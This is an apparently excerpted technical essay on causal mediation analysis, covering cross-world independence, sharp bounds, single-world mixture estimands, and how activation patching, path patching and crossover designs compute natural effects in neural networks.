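Rubinstein and colleagues observe that researchers routinely invoke cross-world independence and that plausible violations are hard to imagine. Researchers usually look for a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects. In 2024, Vo and colleagues proposed a test that can confirm that a particular variable is such a confounder, but Liu and colleagues point out that the test cannot rule out unmeasured ones. Even if researchers could rule out all such confounders, cross-world independence might still be false.

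Andrews and Didelez give a medical example. The treatment A is knee replacement surgery in people over 50, the mediator M is whether the patient walks faster than 0.8 metres per second, and the outcome Y is quality of life. They suppose that a genetic marker U has two effects:

- It damages the natural knee joint and slows walking. Surgery removes this effect, because the marker cannot damage an artificial joint.
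- It interferes with healing, so patients who have surgery are more likely to have scars, which lower their quality of life. Patients who do not have surgery have no surgical scars.

The marker therefore affects M(0) and Y(1, m) but not M(1) or Y(0, m). Among patients who have surgery, it affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among patients who don't, it affects walking speed, and affects quality of life only through walking speed. It does not confound the mediator and the outcome in either group, and all the single-world conditions hold. Cross-world independence fails because patients who would walk slowly without surgery are also more likely to have bad scars after it. Andrews and Didelez call U a cross-world confounder. Type is also a cross-world confounder at North and South.

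Because surgery affects scarring, the example also requires that scars not slow walking. If they did, scarring would be a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects, and the usual check would be relevant. Andrews and Didelez admit that no study has found a gene with all the required properties. They argue that one could exist, because earlier studies found genetic influences on both walking speed and scarring. The example shows that this kind of violation is biologically conceivable, but not that it is common.

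### The size of the error

Andrews and Didelez then simulated the example to see how far the mediation formula would be from the truth. They assigned surgery by a fair coin and drew U from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A logistic equation gave the probability of normal walking speed, with U entering only for patients who did not have surgery. For a continuous outcome, quality of life followed the equation

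Y = β0 + β1 A + β2 M + β3 AU + β4 AM + β5 AMU + ε_Y

where U matters only when A = 1, as in the story. They tried 327,680 combinations of coefficients, chosen to cover a range that they considered clinically plausible. For each combination, their procedure was to simulate a million people, compute the true natural effects from the counterfactuals, and compare them with the results of the mediation formula.

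They also derived the error for the continuous outcome. The true average of Y(1, M(0)) contains the term β5 E[U M(0)]. The mediation formula replaces it with β5 E[U] E[M(0)]. The true value minus the formula's value is therefore

β5 (E[U M(0)] − E[U] E[M(0)])

which is β5 times the covariance of U and M(0). If β5 is zero, the formula gives the correct answer even though cross-world independence fails. The marker then shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the walking speed, so the average depends on U and M(0) only through their separate means.

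When β5 was not zero, the error in both natural effects ranged from −3.3 to 3.3 points, with baseline quality of life between 40 and 60. Andrews and Didelez describe the largest errors as about three residual standard deviations. This matches their text, which gives ε_Y a standard deviation of 1, but their published code uses √10 (about 3.2), which would make the same errors about one standard deviation.

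For a binary outcome, they used a logistic equation, and the formula could be wrong even when β5 was zero. With plausible coefficients, the error was at most 0.02 when β5 was zero and at most 0.04 otherwise. In the worst plausible case, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, missing about two thirds of the effect. The researchers also tried coefficients they considered implausible, including one that implied that normal walking speed multiplied the odds of a high quality of life by 33 among patients without surgery. Their text reports an error of −0.18 for this setting, but their table gives −0.10.

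Errors of 0.04 are small in absolute terms, and they come from one way of violating the assumption. Other violations that fit the same data could produce much larger errors.

### Bounds

A researcher who rejects cross-world independence can still calculate the range of values that the data allow. Suppose a share p of patients have one characteristic and a share q have another. The share with both is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and q. When the mediator and outcome take only the values 0 and 1, the average nested counterfactual is a sum of two such shares:

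E[Y(1, M(0))] = P(M(0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1) + P(M(0) = 1, Y(1, 1) = 1)

Suppose that P(M(0) = 1) = 1/2, and that P(Y(1, m) = 1) = 1/2 for both values of m. Under independence, each term is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the average is 0.5. Without independence, each term can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the average can be anything from 0 to 1. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is correct, because both clinics have these probabilities and the true average is 1 at North and 0 at South. The data are therefore compatible with any average from 0 to 1, and the figure of 0.5 comes entirely from the independence assumption.

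The programme for patients with bipolar disorder gives a less extreme case. Suppose now that quality of life is either good or poor. In the programme, it is good for 70% of patients who manage their symptoms well and for 50% of the others. As before, 80% manage well in the programme and 30% in usual care. The mediation formula gives 0.56 for E[Y(1, M(0))]. The bounds are calculated as follows:

- Lower bound: max(0, 0.7 + 0.5 − 1) + max(0, 0.3 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2
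- Upper bound: min(0.7, 0.5) + min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.8

Since 66% of patients in the programme have a good quality of life, the natural indirect effect is 10 percentage points if cross-world independence holds. Without that assumption, the effect lies between −14 and +46 points, so the data do not show whether it is positive.

Andrews and Didelez calculated bounds for the natural direct effect in their simulation with a binary outcome. The table below shows the settings that produced the largest errors when β5 was zero and when it was nonzero, followed by the implausible setting.

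| Setting | True natural direct effect | Mediation formula | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| β5 = 0 | −0.199 | −0.217 | −0.394 to 0.048 |
| β5 ≠ 0 | −0.055 | −0.017 | −0.424 to 0.566 |
| Implausible coefficients | 0.516 | 0.616 | 0.141 to 1.000 |

The bounds are much wider than the errors in the simulation because they allow for every possible dependence between M(0) and Y(1, m), whereas the simulation uses only one. Only the bounds in the last row determine the sign of the effect.

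Bounds can also be narrow. Each of the two shares in the sum can vary by no more than the smaller of P(M(0) = 1) and P(M(0) = 0). If 95% of patients would take aspirin without the drug, each share can vary by at most 5 percentage points, and the average of Y(1, M(0)) by at most 10. If every patient would make the same choice without the drug, the range shrinks to a single value. Robins and Richardson derived sharp bounds under the single-world model and found that these can be quite informative.

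Researchers can narrow the range with other assumptions. Petersen and colleagues, for example, assume that patients whose mediator would be m without treatment have the same average controlled direct effect at m as everyone else. This is weaker than assuming that each patient's controlled direct effect is the same at every m, but it still connects outcomes under treatment with the mediator without treatment. Naimi and colleagues note that the alternative conditions they reviewed all require some function of the potential mediator to be independent of some function of the potential outcome.

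Andrews and Didelez explain that when the treatment affects a mediator–outcome confounder L, the natural effects become identifiable under a different assumption, that L(1) is a fixed function of L(0). For a continuous L, this holds if treatment never changes the order of patients, so that a patient who would manage symptoms better than another in usual care would also do so in the programme. They knew of no study that had used this approach. They also knew of no sensitivity analysis for cross-world confounding, that is, a method for calculating how the estimates would change with the strength of such a confounder.

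### Cross-world effects as single-world mixtures

In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) argue that rewriting a natural effect without combining two treatments requires assuming that there is a susceptibility marker S, a characteristic that exists before treatment and shows what the mediator would be under one of the treatments.

In one of their examples, the treatment is a COVID-19 vaccine, the mediator is infection and the outcome is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either infection or, rarely, vaccination. S is 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility are enough to infect them if they are unvaccinated. Nabi and Benkeser make two assumptions about it:

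- Necessity: people with S = 0 do not become infected, whether vaccinated or not.
- Sufficiency under control: people with S = 1 always become infected if they are unvaccinated.

Together, these imply that S = M(0). The nested counterfactual then becomes a weighted average over two groups of people:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] P(S = 0)

The first average is the risk of myocarditis if people who would catch the virus unvaccinated were vaccinated and infected. The second is the risk if people who would not catch it were vaccinated and remained uninfected. Each outcome on the right refers to a single treatment, and S is a characteristic that people have before vaccination.

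The two assumptions also imply that M(1) ≤ M(0), so the vaccine can prevent infection but never cause it. They therefore exclude North, where the drug leads some patients to start taking aspirin and others to stop. For effects that involve M(1), Nabi and Benkeser replace the second assumption with sufficiency under treatment. This makes S equal to M(1) and implies that treatment can cause the mediator but never prevent it. One of their examples is an antibody response to a vaccine.

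Rewriting the effect does not identify it. For that, Nabi and Benkeser add three conditions to the usual single-world ones. Among people with the same covariates C, vaccination must be independent of S. Within each group defined by C and S, treatment and mediator must be as good as random. Finally, the outcome must not depend on S once the treatment, the mediator and C are known:

Y ⊥ S | A, M, C

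With these conditions, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is again given by the mediation formula.

The last condition matters for vaccinated people who remain uninfected. The vaccine protected some of them, while others would have escaped infection anyway. The condition requires both groups to have the same risk of myocarditis if their covariates are the same. Since S = M(0), the condition concerns how a person's outcome with the vaccine relates to whether that person would have been infected without it, as does cross-world independence.

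The practical difference is that S might be measurable before vaccination. If it is measured, researchers could compare the two groups directly and find the condition false. If S is unobserved, they must defend the condition with background knowledge, as Pearl's supporters do for independent errors. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their assumptions are plausible in most settings.

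## Are the assumptions trivially true when the input is the only source of variation?

If the treatment is the whole input of a deterministic network, cross-world independence and both independence conditions in sequential ignorability hold automatically. But mediator positivity fails, so the mediation formula is undefined. Activation patching still gives the correct nested counterfactual because it computes it directly from the network's equations, without using the formula or its assumptions.

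### Why the independence conditions hold

The argument's one premise is that the input is the network's only exogenous variable, as in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models. Nothing inside the network is random once the input and the intervention are fixed, as Asiaee states in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026).

In a study of people, setting the treatment leaves every other difference between patients in place, so M(x') varies from patient to patient. In a network, the input is both the treatment and the only thing that could vary. Once the researcher sets it, the potential values are

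M(x') = f_M(x')

Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m)

where f_M stands for the computation up to the mediator and f_Y for the computation of the output from the input and the mediator. Everything on the right is fixed, so both potential values are constants. For example, an attention head has one activation on the text "The managers", however often the researcher runs the network on it.

A constant is independent of every variable. If K always equals k, then for any variable V and any set S of its values, P(K = k and V in S) = P(V in S) = P(K = k) × P(V in S), because P(K = k) = 1. For any value other than k, both sides are zero. The following conditions therefore hold for all x, x' and m:

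- Treatment ignorability: {Y(x', m), M(x)} ⊥ X
- Mediator ignorability: Y(x', m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x
- Cross-world independence: Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x')

Drawing the inputs at random does not change this. In the two-equation model, where M = 2x and Y = x(m + 1), choosing between x = 0 and x = 1 by coin toss makes the observed mediator M random. But M(0), the value of M when x is set to 0, is 0 however the coin lands. It also does not matter that a language model has far more than two possible inputs. Imai and colleagues state their theorem for a treatment with two values, but they note that the same proof works for treatments with more.

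The argument also covers confounders that the treatment affects, which usually break cross-world independence in studies of people. Transformers have many such confounders. For example, an activation L in an early layer depends on the input and affects both a later attention head and, through the residual stream, the output. But L(x) and L(x') are constants in a deterministic network, so they cannot create dependence between the two worlds as they do in patients. A transformer therefore satisfies cross-world independence even though it violates "no mediator–outcome confounder affected by treatment", the condition that lists of assumptions often give in its place.

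When the treatment is a deterministic network's whole input, Y(1, m) and M(0) are constants, as they would be in a clinic where all the patients were identical. Pearl's independent-error model and Robins's single-world model differ in whether they allow these two quantities to be dependent, but constants cannot be dependent, so the difference disappears. The bounds that critics of cross-world independence prefer also shrink to a single point.

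The independence conditions would hold just as well in a network with random weights, so none of this is evidence about how a particular network works. The conditions hold here only because there is no variation for them to restrict, whereas a pharmacologist who argues that aspirin use and drug response have separate causes relies on facts about patients.

### Why positivity fails

The mediation formula for the two-equation model, with x = 1 as the receiving input and x' = 0 as the donor, is

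E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y | X = 1, M = m] P(M = m | X = 0)

When X is 0, M is always 0, so the sum has one term, E[Y | X = 1, M = 0], which is the average outcome over runs in which the input is 1 and the mediator is 0. This average is undefined because M is always 2 when the input is 1, so there are no such runs. A patched run does create this combination, and it returns 1.

More data would not help. Someone who saw only ordinary runs would know that the outcome is 0 when x = 0 and M = 0, and 3 when x = 1 and M = 2. Many equations for Y fit these observations perfectly, and they imply different effects:

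| Equation for the outcome | Y when x = 0 | Y when x = 1 | Y(1, M(0)) | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = x(m + 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y = 3x | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y = 3m/2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The mediator could carry two thirds of the total effect, none of it, or all of it, depending on which of the three equations holds. Cross-world independence is satisfied under all three, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

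The same problem arises in every deterministic network. For a given input x, the mediator takes the value M(x) with probability 1. Imai and colleagues require every mediator value to have positive probability, or positive density, under every treatment, which is possible only if M(x) is the same for all inputs. Nguyen and colleagues stress a weaker condition, that mediator values occurring under the donor input must also occur under the receiving input. This holds only if the two inputs produce the same value, M(x') = M(x), in which case the patch changes nothing. So when the treatment is the whole input, the mediation formula works only when the natural indirect effect is zero.

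*Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) states a stricter version of positivity, which requires the probability of each mediator value to be strictly between 0 and 1. No deterministic network can satisfy it, even if the mediator does not depend on the input, because the probabilities in such a network are exactly 0 or 1.

Imai and colleagues include positivity in their definition of sequential ignorability. A deterministic network whose mediator responds to the input violates positivity, so sequential ignorability is false there, even though determinism makes both independence conditions trivially true.

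The first four lines of the mediation formula's derivation hold for a deterministic network and reduce to a single term, Y(x, M(x')). The derivation breaks down at the fifth line, which conditions on the receiving input x occurring together with the mediator value M(x'). The assumption that fails in the network is positivity, which researchers can check against their data. They cannot test cross-world independence, the assumption that failed at the North and South clinics.

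### Computing an effect instead of identifying it

The table shows that ordinary runs do not identify the natural indirect effect. Patching works because the researcher has the structural equations and can evaluate Y(x, M(x')) directly.

That calculation does not use the independence conditions. At the North clinic, the equations and each patient's type are also enough, even though cross-world independence is false there. The calculation for a network therefore needs neither cross-world independence, which is true, nor positivity, which is false.

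*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts patching with methods that find only correlations, and says patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". That is fair for the size of one effect on one pair of inputs in a deterministic network, because the number has no sampling error and depends on no assumption about unobserved causes. It is less fair for attribution patching, which takes less compute and which the same text recommends for finding candidates. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effect of a patch as if the network were linear, but the researcher can remove the approximation error by running the exact patch.

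Computing an effect also requires access to the equations. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) applies mediation analysis to 12 language models to assess how much their answers depend on the core meaning of a problem and how much on its surface wording. Some of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are closed, so outsiders have neither the weights nor the architecture. They can edit the text and read the answer, but they cannot overwrite an attention head's output. They are therefore no better placed to compute effects through internal activations than someone who saw only the ordinary runs in the table.

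### When the treatment is one feature of the input

Researchers often want to know the effect of one feature of a prompt. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), the paired questions differ only in their numbers or only in the arithmetic operation. Suppose the operation is the treatment, as in "What is 3 plus 5?" and "What is 3 times 5?". The numbers and the rest of the wording are then the prompt background W, which varies from one pair to the next. The potential values become

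M(x') = f_M(x', W)

Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m, W)

Setting the operation no longer determines the two potential values, because both also depend on W. They are not constants, so the argument for independence fails.

Another small model shows how. Let W be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

M = x + W

Y = xWm

Then M(0) = W and Y(1, m) = Wm. M(0) therefore determines Y(1, m) for every m, and cross-world independence fails whenever m is not zero. M(1) = 1 + W also determines W, so mediator ignorability fails even within a single treatment, and neither the independent-error model nor the single-world model holds. W is an ordinary mediator–outcome confounder, like patients' confidence about looking after their health.

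Treatment ignorability is no longer automatic either. It holds if the researcher pairs operations with numbers at random, or uses every operation with every set of numbers. It may fail in text collected from the internet, where people might use smaller numbers when multiplying than when adding.

If the researcher includes all of W among the covariates, M(x') and Y(x, m) are again constant within each background, so the independence conditions hold. Positivity fails again, because the operation and the background together determine the mediator. A patched run is still exact for each pair of questions, since it uses two complete prompts. The dependence matters once a researcher averages over prompt backgrounds or replaces the matched donor with another.

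### Indirect effects between input features

Some published work on neural networks gives formal arguments about identification. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a network that predicts a person's income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status affects education, and both affect job role, but a standard network takes all three as separate inputs and doesn't compute any of them from the others.

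Their proof has two parts. The first treats the output as a function f of the input features, with all the hidden layers merged into f. Setting status to a new value doesn't change education or job role, so status has a direct effect on the output but no indirect effect through the other features.

This is correct, but it applies only to mediators that are themselves input features. It does not conflict with patching studies, which find indirect effects through activations, because merging the hidden layers into f removes the activations from the causal model. Reddy and colleagues hypothesize that an indirect effect is identifiable if and only if the network has connections from the feature to the features it affects. But their proof shows that in a standard network, which lacks these connections, the effect is known to be exactly zero.

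The second part adds connections between the network's input features, following a causal graph of the world, so that the augmented network can compute education from status. To show that direct and indirect effects are identifiable, they need cross-world independence, which means that, given the remaining features, the output with status and education both set is independent of the education that a different status would produce. They derive this by deleting from the graph the arrows that leave status and the features on its paths to the output, then checking that no open path still connects those features to the output.

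The derivation explicitly assumes that the causal graph has no unobserved common causes, so it shows that cross-world independence follows from such a graph when one reads it as Pearl does. It also assumes positivity, because it defines an effect as identifiable if one can compute it uniquely from any *positive* joint distribution of the features and the output. A deterministic network never has such a distribution, because each combination of features produces only one output. If the added connections compute education from status alone, high status also never occurs with the education computed for low status, just as x = 1 never occurs with M = 0.

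In practice, Reddy and colleagues set the features to the required values and evaluate the network, so they do not rely on such combinations occurring. Like patching, this is a computation from known equations, and they save time by using an approximation around the average input.

Their assumption about unobserved causes is still needed to draw conclusions about the world from the network. Suppose the region where people grow up affects both their status and their education, and the data omit region. The added connections would then learn a misleading relation between status and education. The researcher could compute the network's own indirect effect exactly, but it would not match the indirect effect in the world.

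Their experiments test this match. On synthetic data with known equations, the average error in total effects was 0.06 with the added connections and 0.08 without them. For indirect effects, their method had an average error of 1.67, compared with 1.72 for causal Shapley values, an existing method that divides a prediction among the features. Their method did slightly worse on a second measure of error. Identifiability in the augmented network evidently did not make the estimated indirect effects much more accurate.

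### A network with no path around the mediator

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a network, CCW-Net, in which they say mediator–outcome ignorability holds by construction. CCW-Net keeps the weights of an existing network fixed. A new encoder turns that network's last hidden layer Z into one vector for each of several human concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for a network that flies an aircraft. A new output layer, the head, computes the prediction Ŷ using only the concept vectors M.

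Their proof allows for random noise at each stage:

Z = f(X, U_f)

M = g(Z, U_g)

Ŷ = h(M, U_h)

It assumes that the head's noise U_h is independent of the input X and of the earlier noise, U_f and U_g. If someone sets the concept vectors to m, the output Ŷ(m) is h(m, U_h), which varies only with U_h. The concept vectors M that the network would have computed depend only on X, U_f and U_g, so Ŷ(m) ⊥ M | X. A further assumption extends the result to concept vectors that the researcher samples from a separate model.

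This result is stronger than the argument from constants because it holds even with noise inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. It also holds when the prompt background varies, because the proof shows that Ŷ(m) is independent of X and M jointly, so there is no need to condition on X. The result depends on there being no path around M. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past any single attention head, so Ŷ(m) would still depend on the input. A deterministic transformer also satisfies the independence condition given the full input, but only because everything is then constant.

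Rountree and colleagues list positivity as a separate condition and do not prove it. It requires that, for every input, the distribution of each concept's vector has support around the observed vector. Their encoder is an ordinary deterministic network, so each input produces exactly one vector per concept. The distribution is therefore a single point, and its support never includes a vector for the opposite concept label.

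They avoid the problem by supplying the missing vectors. During training, a second model learns a smooth distribution of concept vectors, and they sample from it with the concept's label reversed. During evaluation, they take vectors from similar test inputs, or from the nearest one if none is close enough. In both cases they run the head on the combination. They describe the evaluation as an estimate from observational data, but the outputs for unobserved combinations come from computing h.

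Such combinations arise only when they change some, but not all, of the concepts. Replacing all the concept vectors with those from a donor input would reproduce the donor's output, since the head has no other information. They also aim to estimate interventional effects, which draw mediator values from distributions and do not require cross-world independence.

The proof does not show whether the concepts explain the prediction. Rountree and colleagues apply the same evaluation to CW-Net, an earlier system whose output is also a function of its concept representations. On the aircraft task, the concepts that were actually present carried 94.5% of the effect in CCW-Net and 50.0% in CW-Net, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. Both systems predicted the concepts accurately. A network can therefore compute its output entirely from its concept representations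 and still use them in ways that do not match their labels.

### How often interpretability papers state assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state identification assumptions whenever they make causal claims. They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into separate features), causal abstraction and related methods. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state any.

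They also looked for what they call validation metric substitution, in which researchers support a causal claim with a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, without saying what would make the inference valid. They found it in full in five papers and in part in three. The other two were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the results do not show how common the omission is. A larger audit of 30 papers used two coders and again found no dedicated sections on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. An abstract does not normally show whether a paper has such a section, so a count of zero was likely whatever the papers contained. Lin and Liu treat this count as their most robust finding, but the evidence for it comes from the ten papers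 whose main text they searched.

The two coders agreed in 57% of cases on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu found validation metric substitution in 19 or 26 of 30 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

### Identification or interpretation?

An omission matters only if the claim needs the assumption. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

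- Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the measured outcome reflects the property of interest.

Computing Y(x, M(x')) requires none of the three. Natural effects allow for other pathways, since the direct effect is defined as whatever does not pass through the mediator. If a patch activates a dormant circuit, the consequences are part of the outcome under the patch, and the patched run includes them. Metric sufficiency concerns the choice of Y, which the researcher makes before computing any effect.

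The assumptions become important when a researcher uses the number to describe how the network normally works. A variant of the two-equation model shows why pathway exclusivity matters. Keep M = 2x and add a backup unit D:

D = max(0, x − m)

Y = 3m/2 + D

In ordinary runs, D is 0 for both inputs. The output is still 0 or 3, and all of it comes through M. When a researcher patches M = 0 into the run with x = 1, D rises to 1 and the output is 1. The natural indirect effect is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which is correct for both the original model and the network with the backup unit. But it would be wrong to conclude that M normally supplies only two thirds of the output in the network with the backup unit.

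Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a related point by writing the natural indirect effect as the pure indirect effect plus an interaction term. This gives 2 = 0 + 2 in the original model and 2 = 3 − 1 with the backup unit. They argue that researchers have mistaken the natural indirect effect for the pure one, although the interaction term was present in every patching study. This is also a mistake in interpreting a correctly computed effect.

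Lin and Liu could reply that they use "identification" more broadly, to mean whatever lets a researcher infer a mechanism from evidence. In that sense, pathway exclusivity is an identification assumption, because two networks with different mechanisms give the same ordinary outputs and the same noising result. Unlike in epidemiology, the researcher can test this assumption. Denoising gives 0 in the original model and 3 in the model with the backup unit, and reading D's value during the patched run reveals the backup directly.

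They propose that authors name an identification strategy, list and defend its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For an effect on a single pair of prompts in a deterministic network, the strategy is to run the network, which does not require assuming sequential ignorability. Authors would need to list pathway exclusivity if they also claim that the component performs the same function in unpatched runs.

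## Can a network run the experiment that a study of people cannot?

An experimenter can observe Y(x, M(x')) only by putting the same unit through two conditions and making sure that the first does not change how the unit responds to the second. This is rarely possible with people but routine with a network that has fixed weights and keeps no memory between runs, so activation patching can produce the nested counterfactual itself. Researchers must still decide which of several indirect effects is relevant to their question, and they disagree about whether a patched run supports a counterfactual claim or only a claim about interventions.

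### The crossover design

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes a crossover design for measuring natural effects in people. In the first period, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to treatment or no treatment and records their mediator and outcome. In the second period, the experimenter switches each participant to the other condition and sets their mediator to its value from the first period.

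A participant who starts without the treatment therefore reveals M(0) in the first period and Y(1, M(0)) in the second. In the two-equation model, where M = 2x and Y = x(m + 1), someone who starts at x = 0 has a mediator of 0 and an outcome of 0. Switching to x = 1 with the mediator held at 0 gives an outcome of 1. Someone who starts at x = 1 has a mediator of 2 and an outcome of 3, and switching to x = 0 with the mediator held at 2 gives 0. The two indirect effects follow by subtraction:

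- Natural indirect effect: the first-period outcome of those who start at 1, minus the second-period outcome of those who start at 0. This is 3 − 1 = 2.
- Pure indirect effect: the second-period outcome of those who start at 1, minus the first-period outcome of those who start at 0. This is 0 − 0 = 0.

Activation patching follows the same steps. The donor run is the first period, the stored activation is the recorded mediator, and the patched run is the second period. The donor run uses the corrupted input in noising and the clean input in denoising.

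The experimenter sees M(0) and Y(1, M(0)) in the same person, so the design does not need cross-world independence. It would give the true averages of 100% at the North clinic and 0% at the South clinic.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also analyse a parallel design, in which some participants join an experiment on the treatment alone and others join one on the treatment and mediator together. Nobody takes part in both, so the researcher needs a further assumption, such as Robins's assumption that each individual's controlled direct effect is the same at every mediator value m. Assuming this only on average is not enough. In a population they construct, the average controlled direct effect is the same at every m, but the parallel design gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

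Robins and Greenland's crossover trial has a different design. It randomly assigns both the treatment and the mediator in both periods, so a participant's second mediator value need not match the first. This trial cannot separate the effects without special assumptions.

### Carryover in people

The crossover design still requires consistency, meaning that an imposed mediator value must have the same effect as the same value arising naturally. It also requires no carryover, so the first period must not change how participants respond in the second. To identify average effects, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto need both assumptions to hold only on average. If they hold for every individual, the design also reveals individual effects. If neither holds, the second period provides no relevant information, so the experiment shows no more than one that randomises only the treatment.

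Participants can easily violate the second assumption, for instance by using the first condition as a reference point when responding to the next. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) distinguishes a direct carryover effect of the first treatment on the later outcome from an indirect one, in which the first treatment changes a characteristic of the participant that affects the later outcome. Researchers often vary the order of the conditions to address carryover, but this works only if the carryover effects are symmetric and cancel out on average.

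Waiting longer between periods may help. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses a crossover version of conjoint experiments, which are surveys that ask people to judge profiles with varying attributes. It describes the assumption as potentially strong if all the tasks take place in one study, and suggests interviewing respondents again weeks later, which would cost more.

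The experimenter can run a partial test by leaving the mediator alone for a random subgroup in the second period and comparing that subgroup's average outcome with that of participants who received the same treatment in the first period. A large difference would indicate carryover. Similar averages would make the absence of carryover plausible, but would not show that imposing a mediator value is harmless.

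### Carryover in a forward pass

A forward pass computes a network's output from its input. In an ordinary transformer with fixed weights, it leaves the weights unchanged and discards its activations when it ends, so a run on "The managers" cannot affect a later run on "The manager". Consistency also holds, because the later layers receive only the numbers in the overwritten activation, with no record of where they came from. Both assumptions hold for each input separately, so patching gives individual effects as well as averages.

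The software around the network can break this. When a transformer generates text, it usually caches the vectors computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a patched run leaves altered vectors in the cache and the next run reads them, the patch carries over. If the program filled the cache before the patch, later tokens may read the old vectors, and the output reflects only part of the intervention. Clearing the cache and recomputing the affected vectors solves both problems.

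An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can carry over much more. It may save notes during the donor run and read them during the receiving run. The researcher can restore the files and the conversation to their earlier state, but some actions affect things outside the researcher's control. If the agent books the last seat on a real flight during the donor run, it will find the flight full during the receiving run. A simulated booking system avoids this because the researcher can reset it. The no-carryover assumption therefore holds by construction for a forward pass, but it holds for an agent only if the researcher restores everything the agent can change and later read.

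The partial test for people is stricter in a deterministic network. An unpatched run on the receiving input must give exactly the same output before and after the donor run. The researcher can also overwrite an activation with the value it already has, which should leave the output unchanged. If the overwrite changes the output, the patching code has an error.

### Separable effects

Separable effects depend on splitting the treatment into parts that act on different paths. The idea grew out of Robins and Richardson's analysis of an example from Pearl, which Di Maria and Didelez (2024) recount in *Longitudinal mediation analysis with multilevel and latent growth models*. In the example, smoking affects the risk of a heart attack partly through hypertension. Pearl motivated a natural effect by imagining a change to the cigarette's nicotine and non-nicotine contents, without mentioning any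 intervention on hypertension.

Let X_M stand for the nicotine and X_Y for everything else in the cigarette. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by causing hypertension, and that the other substances affect the heart but not hypertension. In ordinary smokers both parts are present, and in non-smokers both are absent. A nicotine-free cigarette would set X_Y to 1 and X_M to 0. Writing Y(X_Y, X_M) for the outcome, the effects are:

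- Separable direct effect: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- Separable indirect effect: Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

These definitions contain no nested counterfactual and no intervention on the mediator. A researcher who has data only on ordinary cigarettes can still estimate the average of Y(1, 0), provided that smoking is as good as randomly assigned, the mediator does not depend on X_Y given X_M, and the outcome does not depend on X_M given the mediator and X_Y. The mediation formula again gives this average.

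A future trial could show these conditions to be false by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser present this testability as an advantage in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), in reply to the objection that cross-world independence is untestable. At the North and South clinics, a version of the drug that caused no headaches would cure everyone at North and nobody at South, whereas the formula predicts that it would cure 50% of patients at both.

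Such a trial requires a treatment with two parts that can be given separately, one affecting the outcome directly and the other acting only through the mediator. Di Maria and Didelez consider the effect of breastfeeding on a child's weight, with sugar craving as the mediator. They suggest that the nutrients might affect weight directly, while closeness to the mother affects craving. An experimenter could give the milk in a bottle, or recreate the closeness without the milk. The comparison would not separate the two paths if the nutrients also affected craving.

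### Path patching

A researcher can intervene inside the network to give one attention head the input from "The managers" and the rest of the network the input from "The manager". No single prompt can do this, so the researcher cannot divide the prompt itself as a manufacturer might divide a cigarette. In the two-equation model, the intervention sets x = 0 in the equation for M and x = 1 in the equation for Y. The outcome is then 1, as with activation patching.

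Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, does this for individual connections, or edges, between components. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and stores each component's output. Then, for each chosen edge, the receiving component gets the sender's output from the donor run, while all other edges carry values from the receiving run or values recomputed after the change. This is easy in a transformer because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. The researcher subtracts the sender's ordinary contribution from the copy of the sum that goes to one receiver and adds the donor contribution.

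Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, whereas path patching can change it for only one. With path patching, the conditions for separable effects hold by construction, because the researcher decides which input reaches each edge.

### The recanting witness

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when experiments on people can determine the effect along selected paths. They defined this effect by giving each variable's equation the treated values of its causes along the selected edges and the untreated values along the others.

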